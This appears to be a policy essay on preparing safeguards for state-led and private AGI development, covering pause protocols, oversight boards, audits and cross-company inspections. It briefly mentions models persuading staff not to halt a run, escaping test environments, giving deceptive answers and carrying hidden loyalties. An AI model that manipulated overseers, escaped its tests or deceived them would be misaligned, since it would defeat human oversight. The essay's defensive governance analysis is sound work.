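In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse sets out what a US government project would need, without arguing for or against having one. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but doesn't say how many she interviewed, how she chose them or which ideas were theirs. Her proposals have good precedents, but they aren't evidence that experts agree.

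She promises four priorities but names only three. The project should keep measuring how hard alignment is, stay able to abandon the rush to AGI if the evidence is bad, and plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. That plan would include using a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty, which she admits may be impossible. She then lists seven safety features.

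| Feature | What it involves | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports at regular intervals, after large increases in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed ability | CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run | Toyota's assembly lines |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal power to refuse a training run | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
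| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the danger | Special inspectors general |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals, and plans for crises such as a theft or an internal coup | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification project | Ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement | A joint US-Soviet experiment on monitoring nuclear tests in 1988 |
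| Automated research plan | Limits on what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work | Companies' own safety plans, which track this ability |

The pause protocol shows how the features work together. A technician who sees something alarming calls a designated colleague, who stops the run. That colleague has had no contact with the model, so it can't have persuaded them not to act. The technician then justifies the halt in writing, perhaps within an hour, and more senior people must approve each extension. Before the run can restart, the technical staff must give the board a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that continuing is safe), and a supermajority of the board must accept it. A saboteur could use the protocol to stop a run, but only briefly.

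Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project may be able to train much stronger models before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them, and concludes that pauses are likely. A government that founded the project to beat China might not tolerate many pauses. She is right that one project could adopt a single set of limits without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it, but it would still have foreign rivals.

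The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, so the features Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would need to be in statute. She wants Congress to give the oversight board binding authority, unlike the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons plants, whose recommendations the Energy Department can reject.

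The plan covers misuse in much less detail. Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves concentration of power out of her paper, though she asks for a plan to prevent a coup by people inside the project. Her board would judge technical safety and leave strategic uses to others as far as possible. None of the seven features would stop a president from using a well-aligned model against political opponents. Since a democratic state is more likely than a company to abuse AI for surveillance and repression, someone working on state projects should probably spend at least as much time on limiting how the AI is used as on pause buttons.

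Several of the features would be useful even if the project never happened. The law already protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, but a danger from AI may be too uncertain to meet that test. If the test were instead a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, contractors on other AI work would benefit too. Research on tests for extreme abilities, such as guiding an amateur through making and using a biological weapon, would help any developer. The board and its inspectors would be useful only if the state took over.

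### Working on companies

Only people inside a company can change how it trains a model this month. They see each model before outsiders do, and they are the most likely to notice if someone is giving it a secret loyalty. But the company decides how fast to develop AI, and it may use their safety work to justify going faster.

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked people who prioritize safety to quit frontier AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work there isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. Bengio rejected the argument that the United States must automate AI research before China does. He also rejected the belief at each American company that only it can be trusted to get there first. He didn't expect adequate regulation in time,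 although the companies ask for it.

Bengio conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and said he wasn't judging those who stay. He was also recruiting people who leave, though this doesn't make him wrong. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that won't scheme and will respect human safety instructions. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it that month, and he wrote that it and similar groups lack time and "people like you".

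Whether a researcher should leave an AI company depends largely on who would replace them. Suppose a researcher does 10 units of good inside the company, a replacement would do 8, and the researcher could do 5 outside. Staying adds only 2 units, so leaving is better. If the replacement would do nothing for safety, staying adds 10. Leaving could therefore be right for one researcher but wrong if everyone did it, because each departure leaves fewer careful people to replace the next. On the other hand, a mass departure might slow a company when a single resignation couldn't. OpenAI's employees showed that staff have this kind of power when they forced Altman's return in 2023.

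Resignations can also change what the public hears. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on September 9 that he had quit Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, though the heads of leading companies were also calling for a slowdown then. By early October, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had also quit and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Such resignations will presumably get less attention as more people resign.

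Staff can speak out without leaving. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Bengio's advice seems best for people whose safety work mostly makes models easier to sell. It is worse for those who look for accidents or could report a plot, because those checks fail if everyone willing to raise an alarm has left.

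Some of those who leave become auditors, such as Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that a company could now lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He thought even keeping progress at its current pace could be a success, but doubted that politicians would act while nobody outside the companies could see what they had. He wanted them to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near misses as well as accidents, and let outsiders check their safety frameworks against minimum standards.

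An auditor without legal powers sees only what the company agrees to show. Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of its risk report, and the audits in the White House accord are voluntary. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, is trying to get leading companies to inspect each other. Manifund describes the fund's prize of $5–20 million for achieving this, with inspections that are independently supervised and cover dangers such as models escaping from test environments. Competitors have the skill to find faults and little reason to overlook them, but they also have a reason to steal ideas, which is presumably why they would need supervision.

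Safety work on companies would keep some of its value if the government took over. Of the workshop's 34 percentage points, 30 involve existing companies, as members of a consortium, as contractors, or because the state nationalizes or compels them. Their engineers would bring their testing methods with them. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests METR and Redwood Research as sources of experts for a state project's board and audit team. Work on companies is therefore more likely to be useful than the rule implies, because the rule treats the two sectors as separate.

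### Work that reaches both

Published research can reach secret laboratories that outsiders can't enter. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post that assumes states will take over AGI development, asks what the United States should do if it finds a better way to detect deceptive answers. Publishing the method would make rivals, who would otherwise keep using worse ones, less likely to lose control of their AI. The United States would keep its lead because the method doesn't help anyone train a bigger model.

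The post itself raises the objection that some methods do both. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved and more useful. The post proposes leaving out the details that would help rivals most, and accepting a small loss where that can't be done. It also concedes that state agencies won't publish voluntarily, so legislatures would have to require them to. But staff at a laboratory that publishes nothing can still read other people's research, so outside researchers can help the laboratory without its permission.

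Alignment methods can help win wars. Weapons that reliably follow orders would be very valuable to an army, and police that never refuse orders would be even more valuable to a dictator. Publishing such methods lowers the risk of misalignment in both sectors but may raise the risk of misuse. Methods for finding hidden loyalties have less of this drawback.

Government testing institutes already examine companies' models, and their staff could advise a state project. The institutes also fund outside research. AISI, for example, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders. But an institute would have trouble restraining its own government's project. American regulators are less likely to fine a public power plant than a private one, and an AI institute would be in a weaker position with a defense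 laboratory than those regulators are with a public plant.

International agreements could restrain governments from outside. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international AI regulator. Their letter also asked for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A regulator with access to every large project would cover both state and private ones, unlike a pause that applies only to companies.

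Agreed limits on AI development are harder to check than limits on uranium enrichment, because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium but would find no physical trace in a data center of what the chips had computed. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants research on chips that enforce agreed limits themselves. Convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, according to one proposal she cites, while the estimate in a RAND study was several years for development and deployment. Rivals could do this research together, since neither side gains from inspections that the other doesn't trust.

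The rule shows why work that reaches both sectors is attractive when p is so uncertain. The table uses the earlier assumptions (harm of 30% and 10%, with a unit of effort removing 0.5% of the states' risk or 1% of the companies') and adds shared work that removes 0.4% of both. It shows the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, in cases per 100,000.

| Chance that a state builds first | Work on states | Work on companies | Shared work |
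|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 20 | 87 | 50 |
| 34% | 51 | 66 | 67 |
| 61% | 92 | 39 | 89 |

Shared work is never the worst choice in the table, and it is first or close to first in two of the three rows. These numbers are invented, and shared work would look worse if it removed only 0.2% of each risk. But it can be much less effective in each sector than specialized work and still be the better choice, because it doesn't depend on guessing which sector will win.

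### Whether to warn governments

Research on state projects can be set aside until someone needs it. Persuading officials to prepare for a state project is riskier, because it could make one more likely. When Tomasik was writing about arms races for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a friend pointed out that governments that heard about an AI race might take it seriously and join it, which would leave less time for safety research. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the dangers of AI with cadets and staff at West Point. They agreed that the government wouldn't try to stop AI development, since a foreign power would then probably build it first.

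Tomasik took the worry seriously enough to consider promoting international cooperation without saying why. He decided that speaking openly was "not too risky", for five reasons:

- The basic idea is hard to contain, because governments and even popular films already know about super-powerful AI.
- Governments can't design inspections or limits without knowing what they are dealing with.
- Officials who think about the problem decades ahead have time to negotiate and less reason to panic.
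- Analysts of other arms races seldom worry about discussing them, although he admits that those who do worry would keep quiet.
- A specific danger persuades people better than a general appeal for peace.

Events have strengthened the first reason and mostly removed the third. The US government already has classified tests for AI models and has blocked two models, so another essay will do little to alert it to their power. But nobody can now count on having decades to negotiate. What officials hear also matters more than whether they hear anything. Telling a general that AI will decide the next war is an argument for a government project, while warning that nobody can yet control such a system is an argument for caution. If a campaign made both points, the general might remember only the one about war.

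A campaign that makes a state project more likely can add substantial risk. If the risk of harm is 30% from a state project and 10% from a private one, a 34% chance of a state project (p) gives a total risk of 16.8%. Raising p to 40% would increase the total to 18%, assuming that state control itself caused the extra danger. To break even, the campaign would have to reduce the risk from a state project by a tenth, from 30% to 27%, which few campaigns could expect to do.

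Some proposals would raise p on purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed that the government make the leading companies share their plans and work together on safety. The government would also build data centers with no connection to outside networks, and the riskiest training runs would be allowed only there. Outside scientists would get access to large models, and the government would train models for its own use. The project would also build models far more powerful than companies could justify commercially, to learn about their dangers early. The proposal accepted that this might produce a superintelligence by accident. Its purpose was safety, but its main training runs would have counted as a state-led project under the two-part test.

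Tomasik suspected that technical research on alignment was worth more than promoting cooperation between countries. He reasoned that because so many people already want world peace, they have probably found the easy opportunities to promote it. He wrote this in 2013, before either field had much money, and his reasoning applies less to narrow problems such as inspecting data centers.

### Preparing for both cases

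The organizers of the 2025 workshop advise preparing for both state-led and private development. The usual objection is that this spreads a small field too thin, but that depends on how quickly the returns to adding staff fall. If each doubling of the staff in a sector removes the same fraction of its risk, the best division of staff matches the division of risk. Suppose harm is 30% under state-led development and 10% under private development, and p is the probability that development is state-led. Work on the state sector should then get 31% of the staff if p is 13%, 61% if p is 34%, and 82% if p is 61%. Even people with quite extreme views about p would put some effort into each sector.

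This calculation leaves out the minimum size of a useful team. Two people can draft a law to protect whistleblowers, but they can't test a leading model. A funder with a million dollars should therefore probably fund one thing properly. The field, with more than a thousand people and well over a billion dollars a year, is large enough to cover both. Its members also aren't interchangeable, since an expert on congressional oversight wouldn't add much to a company's alignment team.

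On present evidence, most technical effort should go to methods that any developer can use, and most institutional work should go to auditing companies, because they have the most capable models and are already having accidents. A smaller group of lawyers, former officials and security specialists should prepare for a state project by drafting statutes and limits on use in advance. That group should grow if the federal government starts to demand copies of models or to decide when companies may train them. Congress might then have only weeks to act, and could do so in time only if the drafts already existed.
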